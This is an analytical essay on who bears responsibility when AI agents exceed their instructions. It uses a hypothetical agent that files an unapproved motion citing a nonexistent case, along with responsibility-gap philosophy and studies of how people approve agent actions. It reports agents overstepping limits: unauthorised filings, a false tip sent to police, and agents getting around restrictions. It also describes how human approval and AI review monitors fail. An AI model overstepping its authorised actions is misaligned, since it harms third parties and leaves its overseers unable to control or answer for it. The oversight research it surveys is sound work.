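Banks can shift risk in a similar way. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes its customers bear the losses their AI agents cause. Large companies can negotiate such terms, but ordinary customers have little chance of changing them. Bloomberg Government advises companies to ask AI vendors for audit rights and for indemnities against claims of unlicensed practice, though a small law firm on a standard subscription will probably get neither.

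Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe. AB 316 doesn't mention contracts, so companies in California can still agree on how to split a loss. A lawyer's agreement with a vendor doesn't change the lawyer's duties to the court.

### A motion filed at 2 a.m.

Suppose a small law firm in California uses an AI agent in a federal civil case. At 2 a.m. the agent's motion reaches the court with a lawyer's name on it. The motion cites a case that doesn't exist, and the opponent spends $8,000 looking for it and preparing a reply. The outcome depends partly on what the firm told the agent and whose agent submitted the motion.

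| Variant | Who answers to the court | Who pays the opponent | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The firm told the agent to file when ready | The lawyer, and normally the firm | The lawyer or firm if the judge orders it, otherwise nobody | Whether "when ready" covered a motion that nobody had read |
| B. The firm told the agent only to draft | The lawyer, who must explain the filing and her use of the login | Probably nobody if she withdraws it at once | Whether Rule 11 applies to a motion that no person meant to file |
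| C. A second company's agent submitted the motion | The lawyer first, if it went through her account | The firm if the judge orders it, and possibly the second company | Whether one agent could pass on permission to another, and whether the second company owed the opponent a duty |

In variant A, the lawyer gave permission in advance and chose not to read the motion. A judge would probably treat her like any other lawyer who signed without checking. The opponent may still get nothing, because under Rule 11 a judge can award the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent asks for sanctions, and the firm can prevent that award by withdrawing the motion within the 21-day period. The judge can still fine the lawyer, but the fine goes to the court. Without bad faith, the opponent is also unlikely to get anything through the court's inherent power.

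In variant B, the motion is probably unsigned, although the lawyer would have to convince the judge that she never authorised it. She takes responsibility for it under Rule 11 if she defends it the next morning. If she withdraws it immediately, the opponent has few legal grounds against her. Giving a drafting tool too much access is careless but hardly bad faith, and a negligence claim would have to overcome the rule that lawyers owe the other side no duty of care. AB 316 would stop the firm from using the agent's autonomy as a defence in such a lawsuit, but it wouldn't create a duty of care.

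The firm has a better claim against the agent's vendor in variant B, because the agent went beyond a clear instruction. The firm would have to show that the instruction was clear and that the vendor had promised the agent would follow it. The vendor would probably reply that the firm should not have given a drafting tool a password that let it file documents.

In variant C, the firm's agent passes its draft to a filing service's agent, which submits it. If the filing service used the lawyer's account, the court will question her first. If it used another account, the motion doesn't meet the federal rule for her electronic signature, so the judge would have to ask the filing service who had instructed it. The agents' technical permissions would not determine who was legally responsible.

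The opponent could sue the filing service, which can't rely on the special rule for lawyers because it isn't the other side's lawyer. But the claim would still be for purely financial loss, and no clear precedent establishes that a filing service owes a duty to its customer's opponent. Each company could also blame the other, as AB 316 allows.

If the judge orders the firm to pay the $8,000, the firm can try to recover it from the filing service under their contract. If the contract limits the service's liability to one year's fees, say $1,200, the firm would still lose at least $6,800, even if the service's agent had ignored an instruction to wait for the lawyer.

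## Can there be harm for which nobody is to blame?

The law sometimes makes a company pay for a harm even though the company was careful. Blaming someone, however, means judging that they acted badly. When an AI agent goes beyond its instructions, it may cause harm even though everyone involved behaved reasonably. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because it seems that someone should be to blame, yet nobody meets the conditions for blame.

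In the earlier example, a lawyer's agent was told only to draft a motion but filed it at 2 a.m., which cost her opponent $8,000. Whether anyone is to blame depends on what the lawyer, her firm and the companies behind the agent did beforehand, and on how much they should have foreseen.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has three steps.

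1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that they could freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. Some machines learn while they operate, so neither the maker nor the user can predict or control what such a machine will do in a particular situation.
3. Neither the maker nor the user is therefore to blame for some of the harm these machines cause.

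The argument also assumes that nobody can sensibly blame the machine.

Matthias writes that an ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing how the machine will behave. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A lift that learns from the traffic in its building has no complete manual. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, and even a well-designed lift might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor until he misses an important meeting.

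Matthias also describes software agents that act where their makers can't see them, so a maker may not learn of a fault until much later. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to notice the false tip its agent had sent to the Philadelphia police. Matthias doesn't think supervision can solve the problem, because many of these machines are built for work that human experts are unavailable to supervise or too slow to follow. Society must either give up the machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is to blame for some of what they do.

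Today's agents are as unpredictable as the second step requires, though mostly for a different reason. The model inside an agent usually doesn't change while the agent works. The agent is hard to predict because its output is partly random and because it reacts to web pages and emails that nobody could list in advance.

The first step is more doubtful because it doesn't specify what a person has to foresee. Nobody could have predicted that the lawyer's agent would file that motion on that night, but the lawyer could have known that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Matthias dismisses such knowledge. He writes that a figure for how often lifts perform well "is not a guarantee against errors of the machine". That is true, but people can deserve blame for outcomes they couldn't be sure of. A drunk driver who hits someone is to blame even though he couldn't have known that he would.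 Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", though it may well be the main one for the lawyer's opponent.

A person can also have either knowledge or control without the other. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept is defective and that we should replace it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The lawyer didn't know what the agent would do that night, but she had some control because she could have withheld the password.

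### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Matthias considers only one kind of responsibility, culpability, which means deserving blame. They add three others. Moral accountability is the ability to explain one's actions to other people, which a doctor loses if she can't say why an AI system produced a diagnosis. Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to a public forum, which they may be unable to do if a private contractor keeps secret how its software works. Active responsibility means recognising a duty to prevent harm and acting on it.

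False filings open these gaps to different degrees.

| Gap | A lawyer signs a brief without checking it | An agent files a motion against instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | No, because she skipped a check she could have made | Only if everyone involved took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Small, because she can explain why she didn't check, though not why the model invented the case | Yes, because she can't explain why the agent filed |
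| Public accountability | Only if a public body is the filer | Only if a public body is the filer, and more likely if a contractor runs the agent |
| Active responsibility | Often, because she ignored a duty or didn't know of it | Often, because nobody saw it as their job to limit the password |

Within the active kind, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who don't know they have a duty from people who know but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Training helps a lawyer who has never heard that models invent cases, but it did not help Rollo, the lawyer in *Leiske*, who had led his firm's training.

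Closing one gap can leave another open. If the lawyer's firm pays the $8,000, the opponent gets its money back but may still not know why the motion was filed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new law or a better technical tool will close all four gaps by itself.

### The case against the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to Matthias into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that the gaps exist, some accept them without much concern, and some worry about them. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that the gaps exist and argues that they would do little harm if they did.

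Königs imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. She can't control it or predict precisely what it will do once she releases it, and she has made no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. Its unpredictability doesn't excuse her, because releasing an unpredictable machine without precautions was careless. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine had caused the damage, but that deserves none because the machine was autonomous.

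The lawyer is much like this engineer if she gave a drafting agent a password that also let it file. Her instruction was clear, but an instruction is a weak precaution when she could have made filing impossible. Suppose instead that she gave the agent an account restricted to reading and drafting, and that she and the vendor had both tested the restriction. If the agent got around it through a flaw that nobody knew about, it is hard to find anyone who was careless.

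Königs could reply that an ordinary program with an unknown flaw would excuse the lawyer too. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, make a similar comparison with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge occasionally collapses despite everyone's reasonable precautions. But an AI agent, unlike a bridge, can look for a way around a restriction. If a paralegal had used the flaw to file the motion, the paralegal would be to blame. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Königs cites, uses this kind of comparison to define a gap as a case where nobody is responsible for an act that a human would have been responsible for. By that definition the lawyer's second case is a real gap, though a much smaller one than Matthias feared.

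The weak point in Königs's argument is the word "careless", which presupposes a standard of care. Bridge engineers have established standards, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to Simpson and Müller that what counts as reasonable care with AI is the question in dispute. Lawyers already know that they must check citations, but they have far less guidance on which permissions an agent's account should have. Until such guidance exists, a deployer that was merely inexperienced can plausibly claim to have been careful.

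Königs also argues that gaps would not remove people's incentive to prevent harm, because careless people could still be blamed. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mostly about words, because Königs defines a gap as an absence of blame caused by a machine's autonomy, whether or not people want to hold someone to account.

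*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Daniel Tigard, 2021) denies that the gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. If responsibility traces back to a human, there is no gap. If it doesn't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so it is a mistake to demand a culprit, and there is still no gap. That seems right about blame, but the lawyer's opponent could stop demanding a culprit and still reasonably want an explanation and payment of $8,000.

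### Taking responsibility without fault

Someone may be able to accept responsibility for a harm that was not their fault. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* assumes that the gap is real and asks whether certain people could close it simply by declaring that they take responsibility. Königs suggests that a person may have a moral duty to compensate a victim without deserving blame. Danaher describes two comparisons that other philosophers have used to support such ideas. A supervisor can be responsible for the work of people she doesn't fully control, and an owner can be responsible for a trained animal.

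An owner whose gentle dog bites a visitor for the first time would normally apologise and pay the doctor. Similarly, even if the lawyer took every precaution, she can tell the judge that the motion came from her office, withdraw it and pay her opponent's costs. This gives the opponent an explanation and compensation. It doesn't make the lawyer culpable, and if she was careful, there is no reason to want her blamed.

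A statement taking responsibility can also commit the person making it to little, as Deloitte's vague letter about its Australian report showed. It means much more if the person also explains what happened and bears part of the loss. Such statements are also voluntary, so a victim who depends on one may never receive it.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. He starts from tragic choices, in which a person can meet one real obligation only by failing another. A doctor with two patients, aged 50 and 80, may have the time and equipment to save only one. Whichever she saves, she fails the other, and no calculation fully removes that failure.

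According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways: they persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the burden. Handing the choice to a machine may do less harm than handing it to a person, who would then have to carry the burden. But this works only if people accept that nobody fully answers for the choice. Danaher claims this only for some choices, and he adds that some autonomous systems make the burden heavier.

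Danaher defends a deliberate choice to delegate, so his argument doesn't apply to the 2 a.m. motion. The lawyer had kept that decision for herself, and filing the motion resolved no conflict between obligations. His argument would better fit a legal aid office that has room for one more client and lets an agent choose between two families facing eviction. Delegating the choice might spare the staff some anguish. But even if it were welcome that nobody was to blame, the family they turned away would still be entitled to an explanation.

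### When many people each do a little wrong

Königs sets aside harms that arise because many people contributed, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations have long produced this problem. AI adds more contributors, as in their example of an automated car that depends on its driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. After an avoidable crash, each party may have a fair excuse.

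The same can happen with a filing. Suppose four parties each maintain a safeguard, each safeguard fails independently in one filing out of ten, and a false filing goes out only if all four fail. Then one filing in 10,000 goes wrong, or ten in 100,000. Yet each party can truthfully say that 999 out of 1,000 failures of its safeguard did no harm.

This differs from Matthias's gap because there is some fault here. The model's developer could have trained it to stop more reliably, the product maker could have left filing switched off, the firm's IT manager could have issued a login with fewer permissions, and the lawyer could have checked the settings. But each lapse was minor, and even the combined blame may seem too small for the harm. People who insist on a single culprit are likely to pick whoever was nominally overseeing the agent.

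A more promising response is to make one party responsible for checking how the safeguards work together. The deployer is usually best placed to do this, since it chose this agent and connected it to these accounts. If it never checked this, that failure was more serious than any of the four lapses.

Agents can also add people to the chain. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform on which AI agents hire people for physical tasks, such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting. An agent could hire someone to carry a printed complaint to a courthouse, and that person would help file it without knowing that nobody had approved it.

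### The comparison with corporations

A company can answer for something that no single employee did, because it has money and records, can send a director to a hearing, and can change its procedures afterwards. Some philosophers therefore call companies group agents, with beliefs and aims that can differ from those of their members. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI agents could form group agents in the same way. They also warn that accountability is hard to track in large networks of agents because so many parties contribute to an outcome. Danaher reports that the philosopher Christian List goes further, arguing that it may be plausible to give some AI systems a form of moral and legal responsibility.

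*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* compares tracing the source of an agent's decision to tracing one inside a company, where an investigator is more likely to find several contributors than one culprit. The comparison describes the problem well but is much less useful for finding a remedy. A company that pays damages loses money its owners wanted to keep, so they have a reason to prevent the next error. AI agents own nothing, and the agents that worked together on a motion may no longer be running when the judge asks about it.

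Companies also have responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote a description of companies as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". In its apology, Deloitte pointed to a failure of process, which doesn't identify who was at fault. Holding the company responsible therefore shouldn't replace looking for individual fault. In *Leiske*, where individual fault was plain, the judge made Rollo pay and excused his firm.

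Corporate responsibility is most useful when applied to the company that deploys the agent. If all four lapses happened inside one firm, the firm can be to blame for running a bad system, even though no employee did much wrong. Matthias seems to have moved towards this view, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. In the lawyer's case, however, the lapses are spread over three companies, and no single body is responsible for all of them unless a law or contract makes it so.

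### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that some groups of people and AI agents cannot be fully accountable under any rules. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a set of shares, which a fair system must divide among the members of the group under four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only members who affected the outcome receive a share.
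- **Foreseeability:** a member's share is no larger than the probability they could have assigned to the outcome when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share exceeds some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only where people and agents react to each other in a loop, as when a lawyer corrects an agent's drafts and the agent adapts to her corrections. Each agent has an autonomy score from 0 to 1, calculated by multiplying how often it does things its supervisor would not approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

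Let n be the number of members in the smallest loop and a the lowest autonomy score among the agents in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − a. By the foreseeability condition, the n shares then add up to at most n(1 − a). Completeness requires a total of 1, so a fair division is impossible if

a > 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for one lawyer and one agent, and about 0.67 for a loop of three. In an invented financial trading example, the lowest score in a loop of three is 0.70, so each member can take at most 0.30 of the responsibility, which leaves a tenth unassigned. More audits would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency.

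The foreseeability condition is too strict. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone, and he hits someone. Under the condition, his share of the responsibility could be no more than 0.001 and the rest would belong to nobody, although the case involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a fair division always exists below their threshold, but to show this they assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, and the driver's is only 0.001.

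The proof also seems to have a gap. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final limit of 1 − a omits it without explanation. That limit implies that nobody could assign any probability to what a fully autonomous agent does, though a firm that can't see an agent's reasoning may still know from experience how often such agents file things without being asked. Unless Tibebu and Shemtaga can justify omitting the ordinary probability, the threshold doesn't follow.

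Real deployments fit the theorem's other assumptions poorly. The theorem concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, but the developer, the firm's IT manager and the court's portal all affect a filing. It assumes a fixed network, but an agent can contact a stranger at any time. It assumes that the network's feedback settles into one stable pattern, but a false motion is a single act. It also assumes that each agent mixes its supervisor's policy with its own in a set proportion, though an approximate mix is enough.

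The autonomy score misses the acts that matter most here. If an agent's supervisor would approve 98 of its 100 actions, the agent scores at most 0.02, far below any threshold, even if one of the other two actions is an unauthorised filing. Nobody was reacting to the agent that wrote to the Philadelphia police while it worked, so it was not in a loop, and the theorem would not apply however autonomous it was.

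The theorem understates the problem in one respect, because it allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. If only people can hold them, a lawyer working alone with an agent of autonomy a can take at most 1 − a, so any autonomy above zero leaves some responsibility that no person holds.

Some responsibility is left unassigned only because the model treats it as a fixed quantity. But two burglars who plan a break-in together can each be fully to blame for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that courts can already hold several defendants liable for the same indivisible harm, and they propose assigning responsibility to coalitions. They also find that the impossibility disappears if the only requirement is that the group as a whole caused the outcome, which is roughly how a company already answers for the combined work of its staff.

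## Does requiring human approval solve the problem?

If software holds back every consequential action until a person approves it, an agent can't file a motion that nobody has agreed to, so approval is the most obvious remedy for unauthorised acts. But the person also has to notice errors, and people who check a machine's work miss many of them.

### The case for approval

If the lawyer's agent had needed her consent before filing the 2 a.m. motion, the motion would have waited until morning, and she would probably have refused. If she had clicked "approve" without reading it, the invented case would still have reached the court, but the judge could have asked her why she approved it. Requiring approval therefore stops some unauthorised acts. In other cases a person approves the act without checking it, and courts already know how to deal with people who sign things they haven't checked.

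The big agent platforms have adopted similar designs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person what it is about to do, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires them to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also lets a person change the details of an action before the agent carries it out.

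The software has to enforce the pause, because an agent can lose an instruction to ask first, as Summer Yue's did.

Some laws also require human oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that the EU's AI Act treats it as a main protection against risk. Under the Act, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, override it and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this for each decision.

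### How well people check a machine's work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

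These figures show that expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. They don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes at work, because a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust.

People also defer more when checking takes effort. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to verify, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help. This is a problem for legal citations, which can be hard to check because the full text of a decision may be in a paid database.

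Some evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the visit with notes on patients who hadn't. The two sets were almost impossible to tell apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison doesn't show how often the doctors would have caught a chatbot's mistake.

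*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to supervising an agent. Each of the 36 participants had six programming tasks and a coding agent to do the work. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

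In another two tasks, the checks failed visibly. When the task right after one of these had a hidden defect, participants fixed it half the time. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed the defect in only 1 of 11 cases. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. A lawyer who catches one invented case may check the next brief closely, find nothing wrong, and then check less carefully.

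Skill at the task mattered more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners 16.7%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. Mitchell and colleagues warn that relying on agents erodes the skills that overseers need. A lawyer who has stopped doing her own research may gradually become worse at noticing when a cited case looks wrong.

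### What users do with approval requests

Programmers have more experience of approving agents' actions than anyone else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have mostly switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

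Supervising an agent by interrupting it when necessary is sensible for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It works less well for a filing, because an interruption a minute after submission is too late.

The same study estimates that 73% of the actions taken by agents built on Anthropic's models had a human involved in some way. The estimate is based on Claude's reading of nearly a million actions, which it did without seeing the whole task or any later review. It also counts any kind of involvement, so it can't show whether anyone read what they were approving.

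More recent data suggests that human approval often fails to stop dangerous actions. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

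The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result and used it to justify replacing these requests with "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026.

Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. A person approving every action in addition to auto mode would have added very little protection in this test.

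A model that reviews actions can misjudge what the user has authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which such a model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. If a model approved a filing, a judge who asked who had approved it would also get no useful answer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

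People without a technical background did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. A second group decided only on the 10 actions that a model had flagged, which included all 7 overreaching ones, and blocked 53.9% of them.

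A third group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%, mainly because they chose "ask me" for most rules and then said yes when asked.

Some people may have wanted the actions they approved. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to do this, but many travellers would welcome it. Only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach, but a user who understands a request and agrees to it has authorised it. The 59.6% therefore measures how closely people kept to the original task, and it may understate how well they protected their own interests.

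### Choosing which actions need approval

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones. Of the two errors a day, 0.8 would get through on average. Sixty percent is close to the rate in Yan's first group, but those participants had only 18 actions to consider. If the reviewer caught errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about 1.7 a day would get through.

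Now suppose 10 of the 200 actions are irreversible and the firm reviews only those. If errors are equally common in both kinds of action, the agent makes 0.1 irreversible errors a day and 1.9 reversible ones.

| Errors that get through per day | Review all 200, catch 60% | Review 10, catch 60% | Review 10, catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Reversible | 0.76 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
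| Total | 0.80 | 1.94 | 1.91 |

Reviewing fewer actions prevents more irreversible errors only if the reviewer uses the saved time to check the irreversible actions more carefully. At 30 seconds each, 200 actions take 100 minutes to review, which is enough to spend ten minutes on each of the 10 irreversible ones. If that raises the catch rate from 60% to 90%, an irreversible error gets through once in 100 days instead of once in 25. If the catch rate stays at 60%, the firm saves time but lets through more reversible errors and just as many irreversible ones.

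The total number of errors still more than doubles, so this is worthwhile only if irreversible errors cost much more than reversible ones. Let R be the cost of a reversible error and C the cost of an irreversible one. Reviewing everything leads to an expected loss of 0.76R + 0.04C a day, and reviewing only 10 actions at the higher catch rate leads to 1.9R + 0.01C. The second is smaller if

C > 38R

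If a reversible error costs $50 to fix, an irreversible error has to cost more than $1,900. The motion that cost the opponent $8,000 is well above that threshold, provided the firm counts other people's losses as well as its own. If the reviewer of all 200 actions caught only 13.6% of errors, an irreversible error would have to cost just 3.4 times as much as a reversible one, approximately.

The least certain assumption is that the catch rate would rise to 90%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each request uses up, and the decline among Anthropic's testers fits that idea. But even early in a session they caught only about 17%, and Yan's second group did no better with 10 requests than the first did with 18. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden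 defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

Reviewers may therefore need a different kind of check as well as more time. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a finding by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it, though they like this arrangement less. A law firm could have the reviewer list the filings due that day before looking at the agent's proposals, so that a motion missing from the list would stand out. A clearer display may help less than expected. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

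The timing of a check also matters in long tasks. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster when the software chose points during the task for them to check than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checks during the task. A lawyer could similarly approve the list of cases before the agent builds an argument on them. She would still have to approve the finished brief, because the agent could introduce new errors while writing it.

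The software also has to recognise the 10 irreversible actions. Yan tested a program that sorts tools by their likely consequences, and it missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. If a firm's software missed the same share of its irreversible actions, about 0.023 irreversible errors a day would get through instead of 0.01. That is still fewer than 0.04, but most of the remaining errors would be in actions that nobody had reviewed.

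Requiring approval only for irreversible actions is also too narrow a rule for filings. A lawyer can withdraw a motion, and Anthropic could retract its tip to the Philadelphia police, but by then the opponent may have spent money and a detective may have visited an innocent man. It seems safer to require approval for anything an agent submits to an institution, and for any message that makes an accusation or a commitment to an outsider. This may add little work in most jobs. Anthropic's autonomy study classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, even though it counted emails to customers. An agent whose job is to send letters would need many more approvals.

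### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it is often unfair to blame a reviewer for approving a bad action. She coined "moral crumple zone", the term Porter and colleagues use for the nearest human who takes the blame. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

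Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who responded wrongly. Coverage focused on their mistakes, but two of the three had spent most of their careers in planes that largely fly themselves, and the manufacturer already knew that the sensors could ice up. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying.

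Elish doesn't claim every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the cause to its software, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of blame, which can differ from legal liability.

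Her concept applies fairly well to someone who has to approve 200 actions a day. That person can refuse, but has perhaps 30 seconds to decide and sees only what the agent's makers chose to display.

A junior lawyer who checks the citations in an AI-drafted brief is less clearly in the same position as the pilots of Flight 447. The pilots had about four minutes and conflicting alarms. The lawyer is paid to check, and she can look up each case, read it and leave it out if she can't find it. The court takes her signature to mean that she has done so.

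I think this reply is right when the firm gives the junior lawyer enough time and access to the cited decisions. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and she has three hours, or six minutes for each. She can confirm that every case exists and read the cited passage, so it's fair to blame her if she doesn't. If a partner gives her half an hour, she has one minute for each, and the partner has in effect decided that nobody will check properly. She should still refuse to sign, but she could lose her job for refusing a partner. The partner then deserves more of the blame, even if only the junior lawyer's name is on the brief.

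Courts don't always pick the most junior person, as Rollo's penalty in *Leiske* shows.

### What disclosure and certification rules add

Many American courts have responded to invented citations with rules about AI. Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker* sorts these rules on a scale from outright bans to express permission, with duties to disclose AI use and verify its output in between. Some rules treat Westlaw and Lexis more leniently than other AI tools, which may disadvantage people who can't afford them.

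Several of Florida's judicial circuits required people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) explained in its order that a court should not have to work out whether cited cases exist. On 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026) replaced these local orders with a single statewide rule. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Judges can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer impose their own disclosure or certification requirements.

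New York's courts have adopted a rule, Part 161, which according to the NY Daily Record (2026) requires that lawyers and parties who plan to use AI understand its limits and keep fictitious authorities out of their submissions.

A commentary in the National Law Review says that Florida's amendment reinforces a duty lawyers already had. That's largely true, since courts were punishing invented citations under Rule 11 and similar rules long before the amendment. But the new statement about citations is unqualified, whereas Florida's signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". A lawyer who checked carefully but was misled by a faulty database would still have made a false statement, although a judge could choose not to punish her.

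The new wording also doesn't cover citing a real case that fails to support the argument, since the case can still "exist" and have the right name, volume and page. The older requirement of good grounds may cover that error, but its standard is softer.

Requiring filers to certify that the cases they cite exist would probably most clearly benefit people without lawyers, who may never have heard of a duty of reasonable inquiry but can understand this rule. It will help them only if they see it before they file, for example as a line on the form. It won't stop lawyers who sign briefs without reading them, because they will sign the certification too.

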